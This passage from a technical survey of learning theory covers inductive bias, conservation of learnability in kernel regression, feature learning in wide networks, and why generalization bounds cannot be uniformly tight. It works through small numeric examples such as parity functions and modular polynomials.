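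A linear function and a member of H₂ differ by a cubic, which has at most three roots modulo 19, so the two functions agree on at most three of the 19 inputs. If the target is f₁ and all inputs are equally likely, a learner restricted to H₂ therefore has a loss of at least 16/19, or about 84%, whatever sample it receives. A learner restricted to H₁ has no loss once it has seen two different inputs, because two points determine a line. Two points also determine a and b, so if the target is in H₂ instead, the learner restricted to H₂ has no loss after two different inputs and the one restricted to H₁ has a loss of at least 16/19.

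Most samples from f₁ are enough to show that H₂ is the wrong class. A member of H₂ fits three points from f₁ only if the three inputs add up to 4 modulo 19, as 4, 8 and 11 do (their sum is 23). This holds for 51 of the 969 possible sets of three inputs, or one in 19. On the others, the learner restricted to H₂ can't reach zero training loss, but it has no better function to switch to.

A larger class avoids this but needs more examples. The class of all polynomials of degree three or less includes both f₁ and f₂. The values at four different inputs determine such a polynomial, so a learner with this class has no loss on either target after four examples instead of two. The learner still does badly on a third function that Ebtekar and colleagues mention, f₃(x) = 10⌊x/10⌋, which equals 0 for inputs up to 9 and equals 10 for the rest. The best polynomial of degree three or less for f₃ is the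 constant 0, which is wrong on nine of the 19 inputs. Polynomials of degree up to 18 cover every function on 19 inputs, but then a sample doesn't constrain the unseen values at all.

### Prior weights

A learner can instead keep a rich class and give its members different weights. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use a standard bound for this case. Before seeing the sample, we give each hypothesis h a weight P(h), with a total of at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

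R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ)/2n),

where R(h) is the population loss, R̂(h) the training loss, n the number of examples, and the logarithms are natural.

For a single hypothesis h, the probability that the population loss exceeds the training loss by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). To prove the bound, we set this expression equal to δP(h), the probability of failure we allow for h, and solve for ε, which gives the square root. Since the weights P(h) add up to at most 1, the probabilities of failure add up to at most δ.

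Goldblum and colleagues give a hypothesis a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ if its shortest program has k bits. The programs must mark their own end, which makes them slightly longer but keeps the total weight at or below 1. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.06 for a 100-bit hypothesis and 0.59 for a 10,000-bit one. Raising the weight of a particular 10,000-bit hypothesis to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would give it the smaller penalty, but at most 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses can have a weight that large, so almost all 10,000-bit hypotheses have a large penalty under any choice of weights.

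Favouring a few hypotheses raises the penalty on the others only slightly, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the weight. For the 1,024 parity functions on ten bits, with 100 examples and δ = 0.05, equal weights give each function a penalty of 0.223. If one function gets half the total weight and the others share the rest equally, its penalty falls to 0.136, while the penalty for each of the other 1,023 rises to 0.230.

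A hypothesis with a large penalty can still be accurate, since the bound is only an upper limit on its error. The weights affect accuracy when the learner uses them to choose a hypothesis. Suppose that a 10,000-bit hypothesis produced the labels, that the best 100-bit hypothesis gets half of them wrong, and that there are no other serious candidates. With 10,000 examples, the bound (training error plus penalty) is 0 + 0.59 for the true hypothesis and 0.50 + 0.06 for the short one. A learner that minimises the bound therefore picks the short one, which is no better than guessing. It switches to the true one only with more than about 11,200 examples. Under a different programming language, in which the true hypothesis took 100 bits, the learner would have chosen it with the same 10,000 examples.

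Ebtekar and colleagues describe the dilemma in terms of overfitting, where the loss on new data is much higher than the training loss, and underfitting, where the training loss itself is high. A small hypothesis class provably prevents overfitting, and a universal class with a preference for some hypotheses provably prevents underfitting, but neither prevents both unless its bias happens to suit the problem.

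### The conservation of learnability

In kernel regression, the trade-off can be written as an equation. A kernel K(x, x′) is a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Kernel ridge regression predicts a number for a new input x by adding up its similarities to the training inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficients minimise the squared error on the training sample plus a penalty whose strength, r, is called the ridge. When r is zero, the learned function fits every training label exactly. The method matters for neural networks because, in a certain limit of infinite width, training a network amounts to regression with a fixed kernel.

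The bias of a kernel lies in its eigenfunctions, or modes. These are functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each with a mean square of 1 and any two with an average product of zero, such that

K(x, x′) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

Any target is a weighted sum of modes, and regression needs fewer examples to learn the modes with larger eigenvalues λᵢ.

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) measures this with a quantity called learnability. Take a target f with a mean square of 1, and let f̂ be the function that regression learns from n examples of it. The learnability of f is the average of f(x)f̂(x) over all inputs, which measures how much the two functions overlap. For a mode, learnability starts at 0 with no examples, never falls as n grows, and never exceeds 1. The mean squared error is at least (1 − learnability)², so a target with low learnability has a high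 error.

Simon and colleagues prove that, at zero ridge, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to exactly n, whatever the kernel or input distribution. With a positive ridge, they add up to less than n.

The proof is short when there are M equally likely inputs and the sample contains n different ones. For each input, there is a "spike" function that is zero everywhere else. If that input is in the sample, the learned function has the right value there, and the spike's learnability is 1. Otherwise, all the training labels are zero, so the learned function is zero and the learnability is 0. The learnabilities of the M spikes therefore add up to n.

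This result extends to any complete orthogonal set of functions because the learned function depends linearly on the training labels. A single matrix therefore turns the values of any target into the values of the function learned from it. When that matrix is written in terms of a complete orthogonal set, its diagonal entries are the learnabilities of the functions in the set, and their sum is the same for every such set. A positive ridge reduces the sum because the learned spikes then fall short of their training labels.

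This argument uses only the facts that kernel regression at zero ridge fits the sample exactly and that its predictions are linear in the labels. A learner that copies the label of the nearest training input has both properties, so its total is also n.

Simon and colleagues call the conservation law a stronger version of Wolpert's theorem, which averages over all targets. For 100 inputs with two possible labels, Wolpert's average covers 2¹⁰⁰ labellings, whereas the conservation law involves only 100 functions. The law also rules out a kernel that does well on every function. If the inputs are strings of 30 bits, every kernel has an average learnability below 0.001 after a million examples, so a useful kernel concentrates its learnability on the functions that matter.

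### How the errors move

Simon and colleagues also derive formulas for how a kernel divides the total. Let κ be the positive number that solves

n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + r/κ.

The learnability of mode i is then ℓᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ). A mode whose eigenvalue equals κ is half learned, and κ falls as the sample grows. For a target with coefficient vᵢ on mode i, and label noise of variance σ², the mean squared error is

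E = [n/(n − Σ ℓᵢ²)] × [Σ (1 − ℓᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²].

Unlike the conservation law, these formulas are approximations. The derivation treats the values of the modes at the training inputs as independent Gaussian random numbers, although they are not. Simon and colleagues justify this assumption mainly by how well the results match experiments, and say that nobody has yet satisfactorily explained why it works.

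In a case small enough to check, the inputs are the four strings of two bits, with each bit written as +1 or −1. The four modes are the parity functions on two bits: the constant 1, the first bit, the second bit and the product of the two bits. The learner sees two different inputs, with no noise and no ridge.

If all four eigenvalues are equal, the equation for κ gives every mode a learnability of 0.5, and the error formula gives 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Under this kernel, different inputs have zero similarity, so the learner memorises two labels and predicts 0 for the other two inputs.

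Now let the eigenvalues be 9 for the constant and the first bit, and 1 for the other two modes. This kernel favours functions that ignore the second bit. The equation gives κ = 3, so the learnability is 9/12 = 0.75 for each favoured mode and 1/4 = 0.25 for each of the others. The errors are about 0.17 on the favoured modes and 1.5 on the others. The average error has risen from 0.5 to 0.83, even though the total learnability is still 2.

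The table also gives the exact values, averaged over the six possible pairs of training inputs. In each cell, the first number is for the two favoured modes and the second for the other two.

| Eigenvalues | Learnability, formula | Learnability, exact | Error, formula | Error, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 4, 4, 1, 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.25, 1.00 | 0.22, 1.02 |
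| 9, 9, 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.77, 0.23 | 0.17, 1.50 | 0.18, 1.25 |
| 81, 81, 1, 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.83, 0.17 | 0.06, 4.50 | 0.17, 1.47 |

Under the formula, the two errors in each row multiply to ¼, so dividing one by three multiplies the other by three. The exact errors roughly follow this pattern for mild biases, but for the strongest bias the formula gives an error three times too high on the unfavoured modes. The approximation is meant for far more than four modes and two examples.

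An error above 1 is worse than ignoring the data, since predicting 0 everywhere gives an error of 1. With eigenvalues 9, 9, 1, 1, the learner predicts that an unseen input has 0.8 times the label of the input with the same first bit, if that one is in the sample. When the label is the second bit, this prediction always has the wrong sign. The exact error on that target is 1 with no examples, 1.31 with one, 1.25 with two, 0.81 with three and 0 with all four. Simon and colleagues derive a condition for this initial rise. At zero ridge, the target's eigenvalue must be below Σλᵢ²/(2Σλᵢ), which is 4.1 here. They describe the rise as overfitting, in which the learner mistakes a hard mode for easier ones.

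Adding a ridge reduces this damage but lowers total learnability. With the same eigenvalues and a ridge of 7.2, the formulas give κ = 9 and learnabilities of 0.5 for the favoured modes and 0.1 for the others. Total learnability falls from 2 to 1.2. The error doubles to 0.34 on the favoured modes but falls from 1.5 to 1.09 on the others. The average error falls from 0.83 to 0.72, so a kernel learner with lower total learnability can have a lower average error.

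### Kernels and wide networks in experiments

Simon and colleagues tested the conservation law on ten evenly spaced points around a circle, using kernels that describe infinitely wide networks. The modes of these kernels are a constant function and waves of increasing frequency. The researchers used each of the ten modes in turn as the target, with the same n training points, and added up the ten learnabilities. The total was exactly n for kernel regression and approximately n for real networks of large but finite width, whatever the activation function and number of layers.

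The approximate formulas also predicted learnability and error closely on a circle of 256 points, on strings of bits, on spheres, and on pairs of classes from CIFAR10 and MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits). The image tasks with higher learnability had more of their weight on modes with large eigenvalues. In a test on eight-bit inputs, Simon and colleagues narrowed the networks from infinite width to 20 units per layer, and the predictions remained informative down to a width of 50. These problems are small, and Simon and colleagues left larger tests to later work.

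The law also gives a lower bound on the error in learning a parity function when the inputs have d bits, with d odd, and the kernel is unchanged when the inputs rotate. The kernel of every infinitely wide, fully connected network has this property. Of the 2ᵈ⁻¹ parity functions that use an odd number of bits, the one that uses all d has the smallest learnability. These learnabilities add up to at most n, the number of training examples, so the smallest is at most n/2ᵈ⁻¹. With 31 bits and a million examples, the smallest learnability is below 0.001, and the error for that function is above 0.998. A learner that only considers parity functions needs 31 linearly independent examples to find the right one.

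### Networks that change their own kernel

That comparison also shows that the conservation law doesn't cover learners whose predictions are not linear in the labels, such as the one that eliminates parity functions. With 20 random examples of ten bits each, this learner almost always finds the right parity function. Its learnabilities over the 1,024 parity functions therefore add up to more than 1,000, while those of any fixed kernel add up to at most 20. Its high accuracy on parity functions is offset by lower accuracy on the labellings that no parity function fits, which are nearly all of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible ones.

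The law can also fail for neural networks that learn features. During training, a network may change its internal representation of the inputs, and therefore its kernel, in response to the labels. But the *Lecture notes* (2026) on Gaussian processes and feature learning explain that if the width goes to infinity while the number of examples stays fixed, the kernel depends only on the inputs, not the labels. This holds when the network's output is scaled by one over the square root of the width. Under mean-field scaling, where the output is scaled by one over the width, the representation still changes during training even in the infinite-width limit.

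In *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) describe how one large training step changes the kernel of a two-layer network. Their data come from a single-index model, in which the label depends only on the input's position along one unknown direction, plus noise. After the step, the kernel is approximately the original one applied to inputs stretched along that direction. This raises the eigenvalues of modes aligned with the target.

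Lobo and colleagues then fit the output weights by ridge regression on a separate sample of N examples. The kernel is fixed again during this second stage, so the conservation law applies and the total learnability is at most N. The earlier training step used the labels of the first sample to change how this total is divided among the modes, but did not increase it. Simon and colleagues prove that raising one eigenvalue, with the others fixed, never increases the learnability of any other mode, so the new kernel is unlikely to suit a target that depends on a different direction.

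A learned kernel doesn't always predict better than the initial one, even on the target it was trained on. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, study networks without nonlinearities after one training step, using inputs that vary more along one direction than along any other. They find that ridge regression with the learned kernel gives the initial kernel's predictions multiplied by a constant of at least 1. The constant partly reverses the shrinkage caused by the ridge, but it also amplifies the noise. At zero ridge the constant is 1, so the predictions don't change.

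The exchange improves accuracy if the special direction is pronounced enough and the target is sufficiently aligned with it. Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that, with one example for every five input dimensions and a very pronounced direction, the learned kernel has an advantage once the signal along that direction exceeds a sixteenth of the noise variance. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, or the target has no component along the special one, the learned kernel never beats the original with the best choice of ridge.

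The change can be abrupt as the number of training examples grows. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks with added noise on parity functions that depend on only a few of many input bits. Alignment with the target was absent below a critical sample size and rose suddenly above it. With 1,000 examples, a few neurons had aligned strongly with the target while most had not. The corresponding fixed kernel improved only gradually. Their first theory predicted the onset but underestimated the improvement after it, because it left out a feedback effect: neurons that start out slightly better aligned receive larger updates. A version that includes the selection of relevant inputs matched the measured errors.

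In *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026) prove how much feature learning can reduce error. They study an idealised two-layer network under mean-field scaling, trained by gradient descent with added noise. The data are single-index, meaning the label depends on the input through one hidden direction, with d input dimensions and N examples. Standard methods using the network's initial kernel have error at least of order dˢ/N, where s is 1 if the label has a linear trend along the hidden direction, 2 if its simplest trend is quadratic, and so on. The trained network has error of order d/N for any s, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and s = 3, and ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.01 takes at least 100 million examples with the fixed kernel and 10,000 with the trained network.

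The theorem describes the network at the end of training, which is guaranteed to be reached but may take time exponential in N. It therefore shows what can be learned from the data, but not whether a practical amount of computation is enough to learn it.

Shang and colleagues argue that their result is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem. They call the problems that feature learning solves "inexpensive lunches", because the structure is already in the data but the learner needs examples to find it. The architecture and the training method determine which structure the learner can find. Their theorem requires the function that turns the position along the hidden direction into a label to be the network's own activation function. They also construct a single-index target with a different function, for which the same network's error does not go to zero however many examples it receives.

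## Why a biased learner cannot always tell when it is doing well

A learner with a strong bias does well on some distributions and badly on others, so its user needs to know which kind produced the sample. The training loss isn't enough to determine this, because a learner with a rich hypothesis class can often fit the sample in both cases. Gastpar and colleagues study overparameterised settings, where no learner reliably reaches low loss across the distributions considered. They prove that no quantity computed from the sample and the trained model, such as the size of the network's weights, accurately estimates the loss on new data for every learner and distribution. For some learners, even adding a complete description of the learner isn't enough for an accurate estimate.

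### Estimability

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the population loss that holds with high probability over the sample. It usually has the form

L_D(A(S)) < L_S(A(S)) + C(A(S), S),

where A(S) is the hypothesis that learner A returns from the sample S, L_S is the training loss, and C is some measure of complexity. A bound is vacuous if it promises nothing better than random guessing. It is tight if it is close to the true loss, and uniformly tight if it is close for every learner and every distribution.

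Gastpar and colleagues turn the question of tight bounds into one about estimation. A hypothesis class H is (ε, δ, n)-estimable if there is a function E, the estimator, such that

|E(A(S), S) − L_D(A(S))| < ε

with probability at least 1 − δ over a sample of n examples. The same E has to work for every learner that returns hypotheses from H and for every distribution that H realises.

An estimator accurate to within ε gives a tight bound, because adding ε to its output gives an upper bound that exceeds the loss by less than 2ε. Conversely, a tight bound is an accurate estimator. For realisable distributions, a uniformly tight bound therefore exists if and only if the class is estimable. Allowing noisy labels only adds distributions the estimator must handle, so an impossibility proof for realisable distributions also covers the noisy case.

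When the sample is much larger than the VC dimension, any learner's training loss is an accurate estimate of its population loss. With smaller samples it may not be, so it can be hard to tell how well the learner is doing.

### Estimates from the sample and the hypothesis

Suppose again that 100 inputs are equally likely, coin flips set their labels, and the learner draws 50 examples. A lucky learner returns the true labelling and has no loss, while an ordinary learner returns a random labelling that fits the sample and, as before, has a loss of about 0.30.

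The estimator receives only the sample and the labelling the learner returns. Coin flips produced the true labelling, so given the sample, it is equally likely to be any labelling that fits. The lucky learner's output is therefore a random fitting labelling, like the ordinary learner's, and the estimator returns low values equally often for both. A low value is accurate only for the lucky learner and a high value only for the ordinary one, so the estimator can't be accurate to within ⅛ much more than half the time for both.

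Gastpar and colleagues prove this for any class with a large VC dimension d and any sample size n up to d/2. Around half the time, the estimator is off by at least about (d − n)/4d, either for learners that return the true hypothesis or for learners that return a random hypothesis that fits the data. This minimum error is ⅛ when n is half of d, and approaches ¼ when n is much smaller than d.

The paper's summary of the result as a failure on at least 49% of combinations of learner and distribution is a little too simple. In the example, an estimator that always returns 0.30 is accurate for almost every combination, because very few learners favour the true labelling. But it is wrong whenever the learner has the right bias, and an explanation of successful learning has to cover those cases.

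A valid upper bound on loss must also be too pessimistic in some cases. Given any complexity measure C used as a bound, consider the learner that returns the fitting hypothesis with the smallest C. In an overparameterised setting, this learner's loss is above some α on some distribution. If the bound is valid there, C is also above α for the hypothesis the learner returns. The true hypothesis fits the sample too, so its C is at least as large. A different learner that returns the true hypothesis therefore has zero loss but a bound above α.

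Gastpar and colleagues use margin bounds to illustrate the problem. These upper bounds on the loss are small only when every training input lies far from the boundary between the two labels. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, a plane through the centre separates the labels, and the learner favours that plane. The learner has no loss, but the bound is large because some training inputs lie very close to the plane. With 50 examples in 100 dimensions, the nearest is typically about 0.0025 away.

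Gastpar and colleagues think the theorem also covers bounds based on VC dimension, weight norms or the flatness of the training loss around the trained weights, since their formulas contain no term for the training method. They acknowledge that people could disagree about which bounds belong in this category. The theorem does not imply that any particular bound is loose for a particular network and dataset.

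### Estimates that use the learner's full description

Knowing how the learner works can make its loss easy to estimate. In an extreme case, a learner ignores its sample and always returns the same hypothesis. Its training loss is then an accurate estimate of its population loss, because the sample played no part in choosing the hypothesis. Gastpar and colleagues therefore define a second kind of estimability, in which the estimator receives the sample and a complete description of the learner, and has to be accurate only for that learner.

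*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example where even this is not enough. It amounts to choosing the forecaster with the best record on ten yes-or-no questions from a group of 1,025. One forecaster is always right and the others guess. With probability about 37%, exactly one guesser also has a perfect record, and we cannot tell the two apart from their records. In that case, the chosen forecaster's true accuracy is equally likely to be 1 or ½, even though we know exactly how we chose. Feldman and colleagues prove that no estimator of this accuracy has a mean squared error below 1/64.

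The theorem of Gastpar and colleagues has the same structure. We divide the class into a favoured part, on which the learner does well, and the rest. If the whole class is an overparameterised setting, a learner that does well on the favoured part must often fail on the rest. If samples from the two parts often look alike, we can draw one from each so that the two are identical with some probability γ. When they are identical, the learner returns the same hypothesis for both and the estimator returns the same number. But the loss is below ε if the sample came from the favoured part and above α if it came from the rest, so the number is wrong by at least (α − ε)/2 in one of the two cases.

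Let δ be the probability that the learner fails on the favoured part, and δ′ the probability that it succeeds on the rest. Then on at least one of the two parts, the estimator's error is at least (α − ε)/2 with probability at least ½(γ − δ − δ′). For example, with ε = 0.05, α = 0.45, δ = δ′ = 0.1 and γ = 0.8, the error is at least 0.2 with probability at least 30%. As the learner improves on the favoured part, ε and δ fall, so both lower bounds rise. Gastpar and colleagues call this a trade-off between learnability and estimability.

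Despite the trade-off, bad learners aren't always easy to assess. If we reverse every prediction of a learner that chooses between two labels, it does badly on the favoured part, but its loss is exactly as hard to estimate as before.

### A learner that favours 32 parity functions

Parity functions on ten bits show that a learner cannot always tell from a sample which function produced its labels. Suppose a learner favours the 32 parities that use only the first five bits, and returns one that fits the sample whenever one exists. In the following sample of five examples, a space separates the first five bits from the last five.

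| Input | Label | Parity of bits 1 and 3 | Parity of bits 3 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10000 00100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01000 01001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 00100 10000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00010 00010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 00001 11000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The parity of bits 1 and 3 is the only favoured function that fits the training data, so the learner returns it. But 31 other parities also fit, including the parity of bits 3 and 8. The loss is 0 if the favoured function is the true one and ½ if any of the others is.

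This happens whenever the first halves of the five inputs are independent, meaning that none of them is a bitwise sum of others or all zeros. Five independent strings of five bits match each of the 32 possible sets of labels to exactly one favoured parity. So one favoured parity fits whatever the true parity is. The probability that five random strings are independent is

½ × ¾ × ⅞ × 15/16 × 31/32 ≈ 0.298,

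or about 30%. On these samples, a random favoured parity and a random unfavoured one both make all 32 sets of labels equally likely, so the labels contain no evidence about which kind produced them.

If the true parity is equally likely to be favoured or unfavoured, an estimate of ¼ on these samples is always off by exactly ¼, and any other estimate is off by more than ¼ half the time. The estimator is therefore wrong by at least ¼ in about 15% of all samples. If all 1,024 parities are equally likely, the learner's choice is right in only one in 32 such samples, so an estimate of ½ is usually correct. But an estimator that returns ½ on these samples fails on 30% of all samples from every favoured parity, where the learner's loss is 0. An estimator that returns 0 fails equally often on the unfavoured parities.

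The other 70% of samples are more informative. If the true parity is favoured, two or more favoured parities fit. If it is unfavoured, then in about 38% of all samples no favoured parity fits, which shows that the bias was wrong.

Gastpar and colleagues prove similar results for all learners that favour a linear family of 2ⁿ parities at sample size n. When inputs have d bits and n is less than d, any estimator of such a learner's loss is off by at least 0.25 with probability at least 14% for some parity. For learners that don't randomise, this probability is at least 32% when n is between 6 and d.

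Estimates of the loss are worse with more labels. With 11 labels, the inputs are strings of digits from 0 to 10, and each function multiplies the digits by fixed coefficients and adds them up modulo 11. Two different functions agree on one input in 11, so the loss is either 0 or about 0.91. Gastpar and colleagues prove that any estimator is off by about 0.45 with probability above 40%. A coin flip between 0 and 0.91 would be wrong half the time, so knowing the learner and the sample helps little. Estimates get worse because random strings are more often independent when each digit has more possible values. With five examples and a learner that favours functions of the first five digits, every set of labels fits exactly one favoured function in about 90% of samples, compared with 30% for parities.

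In these theorems, the favoured family grows with the sample. If the learner keeps favouring the same 32 parities but sees ten examples, the labels from an unfavoured parity fit a favoured one only about 3% of the time. A fit is then much better evidence that the bias is right. The theorems describe learners that use all the information in their sample to choose a hypothesis, leaving none to check it.

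### The failure of uniform convergence

Most classical bounds rely on uniform convergence: on a typical sample, the training loss is close to the population loss for every hypothesis in the class at once. This fails for the class of all functions a large network can express, since the network can fit random labels. Theorists therefore tried smaller classes, such as networks with small weights. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that this approach can fail however small the class is.

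*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) defines the tightest possible such bound. We fix the learner and the distribution, and keep only the hypotheses that the learner returns on typical samples. If we removed any more, the class would no longer cover the learner's output.

Nagarajan and Kolter's simplest counterexample is a linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that weakly signal the label, which is +1 or −1, and a very large number of coordinates with random noise. After one training step, the classifier's weights are proportional to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. With 100 training examples, a million noise coordinates and a suitable signal strength, the signal in a new example contributes 0.5 towards the correct label and the noise contributes about ±0.01, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training example, the total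 is about 1.5, because the weights also contain that example's own noise.

Suppose we reverse the noise in every training example and keep the signal. The stored noise then counts against the correct label, the total becomes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the classifier gets all 100 examples wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed sample was as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound must hold for every remaining hypothesis on nearly all samples, so it must allow for this classifier on such a reversed sample, where its sample loss is 1 and its population loss is close to 0. The bound on the gap between the two losses is therefore close to 1, even though the classifier is nearly perfect.

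Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as they added training data. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them. In networks they trained on handwritten digits, several published bounds rose with the sample size while the test error fell.

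Gastpar and colleagues consider their result more general because it covers every kind of bound, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter's covers only uniform convergence and is proved only for a linear classifier. But Nagarajan and Kolter's result is usefully more specific, because it shows a failure on a known distribution where the learner does well, while the theorem of Gastpar and colleagues shows only that a failure occurs somewhere in a set of distributions. In the linear example, the direct calculation above shows that the loss is low, so the difficulty lies in the method of proof.

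*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux and Marcus, 2026) reviews more recent bounds that consider only the part of the parameter space that training visits. Some of these bounds are not vacuous, which is compatible with both impossibility results because a bound can be informative on some distributions without being tight on all of them.

### Tests of published measures

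Before these theorems, Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested more than a dozen proposed bounds on trained networks in a 2020 paper, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. None was uniformly tight, and almost all were vacuous on current tasks. Gastpar and colleagues think their theorem on estimates computed from the sample and hypothesis partly explains this. A bound that holds without any assumption about the learner or the distribution must be loose in many cases where the learner does well.

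A well-known exception to vacuous bounds came from Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy in 2017. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which extends the idea of prior weights to learners that return a random hypothesis. We choose a distribution P over hypotheses before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution Q. A standard version of the penalty is

√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / 2(n − 1)),

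where KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a distance of 5,000 gives a penalty of 0.22, while a distance of 100,000 gives one of 1, which is vacuous.

Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds on the MNIST digits for networks with many more parameters than examples. Gastpar and colleagues argue that this success depends on unstated assumptions, such as that stochastic gradient descent finds, with high probability, a flat minimum not too far from its starting point. Other tasks would need a different P. For a fixed P, the theorems of Gastpar and colleagues imply that the bound is loose on many other distributions. This doesn't reduce the bound's value on MNIST, but the bound alone can't explain why P suited MNIST.

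Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many such measures are fragile as well as loose: small changes to training alter the measure drastically but barely affect the network's accuracy. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, and computed the path norm, a measure based on the weights along every route from input to output. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another common optimiser, at the same rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. When they reduced Adam's learning rate to 0.001, the path norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as they added data. The test error was similar in all three cases.

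A widely used PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the optimiser but gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, although CIFAR10 is much harder. Zhang and Louis also examined some of the tightest existing bounds, which Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained in 2022 by compressing the network. Most of the bound came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and grew with the sample size until it was close to the test error, while the complexity term hardly changed. The bound was tight mainly because the compressed network no longer fitted its training data.

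One measure did follow the difficulty of the three datasets. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, so it reflects the architecture's bias before training. Zhang and Louis found it both tight and sensitive to label noise, but they compute it with an infinite-width approximation that ignores the optimiser and can't capture feature learning. They accept that a sensitive measure might be good if changing the optimiser alters the function the network learns, but they object to measures that change when the function doesn't. They show that if a network's output doesn't depend on the overall scale of its weights, the weights can be made much larger at every training step without changing any prediction, and this increases any measure based on their size.

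Zhang and Louis describe their work as complementary to that of Gastpar and colleagues. A measure can be robust without being uniformly tight, and the architecture-based measure is an example. It works on these image datasets because the architecture happens to favour functions that suit them.

### Stable learners

The trade-off does not settle which learners have tight bounds. *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer. It averages over a set of distributions, so an estimator need only be accurate for most of them.

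The negative results concern learners that return a member of some set F whenever one fits the sample. For any class of large enough VC dimension d and any sample size up to √d/10, there is a set F such that, for every learner with this bias, any estimator of the learner's error is off by at least ¼ with probability at least 1/6, averaged over a collection of distributions that F realises. A similar result holds if F contains about 2ⁿ functions for a sample of n examples and any two of them are nearly orthogonal, which means that they agree on close to half of all inputs. Any two distinct parity functions agree on exactly half.

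A learner has a tight bound if it is stable, which roughly means that removing a block of examples barely changes its loss. The estimator trains the learner without the block and tests it on the block. This measures the loss of a slightly different hypothesis, but stability implies that the loss after training on the full sample is close to it. The parity learner is not stable. If we remove one of the five examples in the table, two favoured parities fit the rest, and the learner may switch to the wrong one. Testing on the removed example doesn't show whether the true parity is favoured, because the two candidates always disagree on it and the learner gets it right half the time in either case.

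A learner can be stable even with a large hypothesis class and zero training loss. The learner that memorises its sample and predicts 0 for everything else always has zero training loss, and its population loss is the probability that a fresh input is unseen and has the label 1. Feldman and colleagues estimate such losses by the fraction of sample draws whose input has the label 1 and occurs exactly once. With 50 draws from 100 equally likely inputs, all labelled 1, the loss averages 0.605 and the estimate averages 0.611. If all the labels are 0, both are zero. The mean squared error of the estimate is at most of order 1/n on every distribution.

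This learner is biased towards the label 0 and does well on distributions where 1 is rare, yet its loss is easy to estimate. The trade-off doesn't apply because samples from those distributions look different from samples in which 1 is common, so the overlap γ is close to zero. Feldman and colleagues extend the method to learners that combine a classifier from a class of bounded VC dimension with a memorised list of exceptions. So a learner can be biased and fit every example, and its loss can still be estimated. The loss becomes hard to estimate when the bias favours hypotheses that can't be distinguished from very different ones using the sample.

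Gastpar and colleagues also relate tight bounds to the conditional variance of the loss, which measures how much the loss can still vary once the sample is known. When the parity learner has an ambiguous sample and favoured and unfavoured parities are equally likely, the loss is 0 or ½ with equal probability. Its variance is then 1/16, which is also the lowest mean squared error that any estimator of the loss can reach on that sample. They list as open questions what happens for sample sizes between √d and d, and whether a single quantity is both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound.

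Whether large networks are stable enough is hard to establish. Ebtekar and colleagues give the most common definition, uniform stability, which limits how much removing any one example can change the loss on any input. It guarantees that the training and population losses are close, but it is a much stronger condition than the one above. The memorising learner fails it, since removing an example labelled 1 completely changes the prediction for that input. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that stability bounds also need limits on how steeply the loss can change with the weights, and that such limits are unavailable for the losses used with neural networks. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by calculating, for a particular network and training method, the most that replacing a limited number of examples could change the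 result.

### Validation sets and assumptions

A learner's loss can be measured directly on a validation set, which is a set of labelled examples that the learner doesn't train on. With 1,000 such examples, the measured loss is within 0.043 of the population loss at least 95% of the time, for any learner and any distribution. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because their estimators have no validation set.

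For the parity learner, five extra examples are enough to check its hypothesis. A wrong parity has a loss of ½, so it predicts all five correctly only once in 32 times, and the check catches it about 97% of the time. But the learner can't use those five examples to choose its hypothesis, so if it has ten examples in all, the check leaves only five for training.

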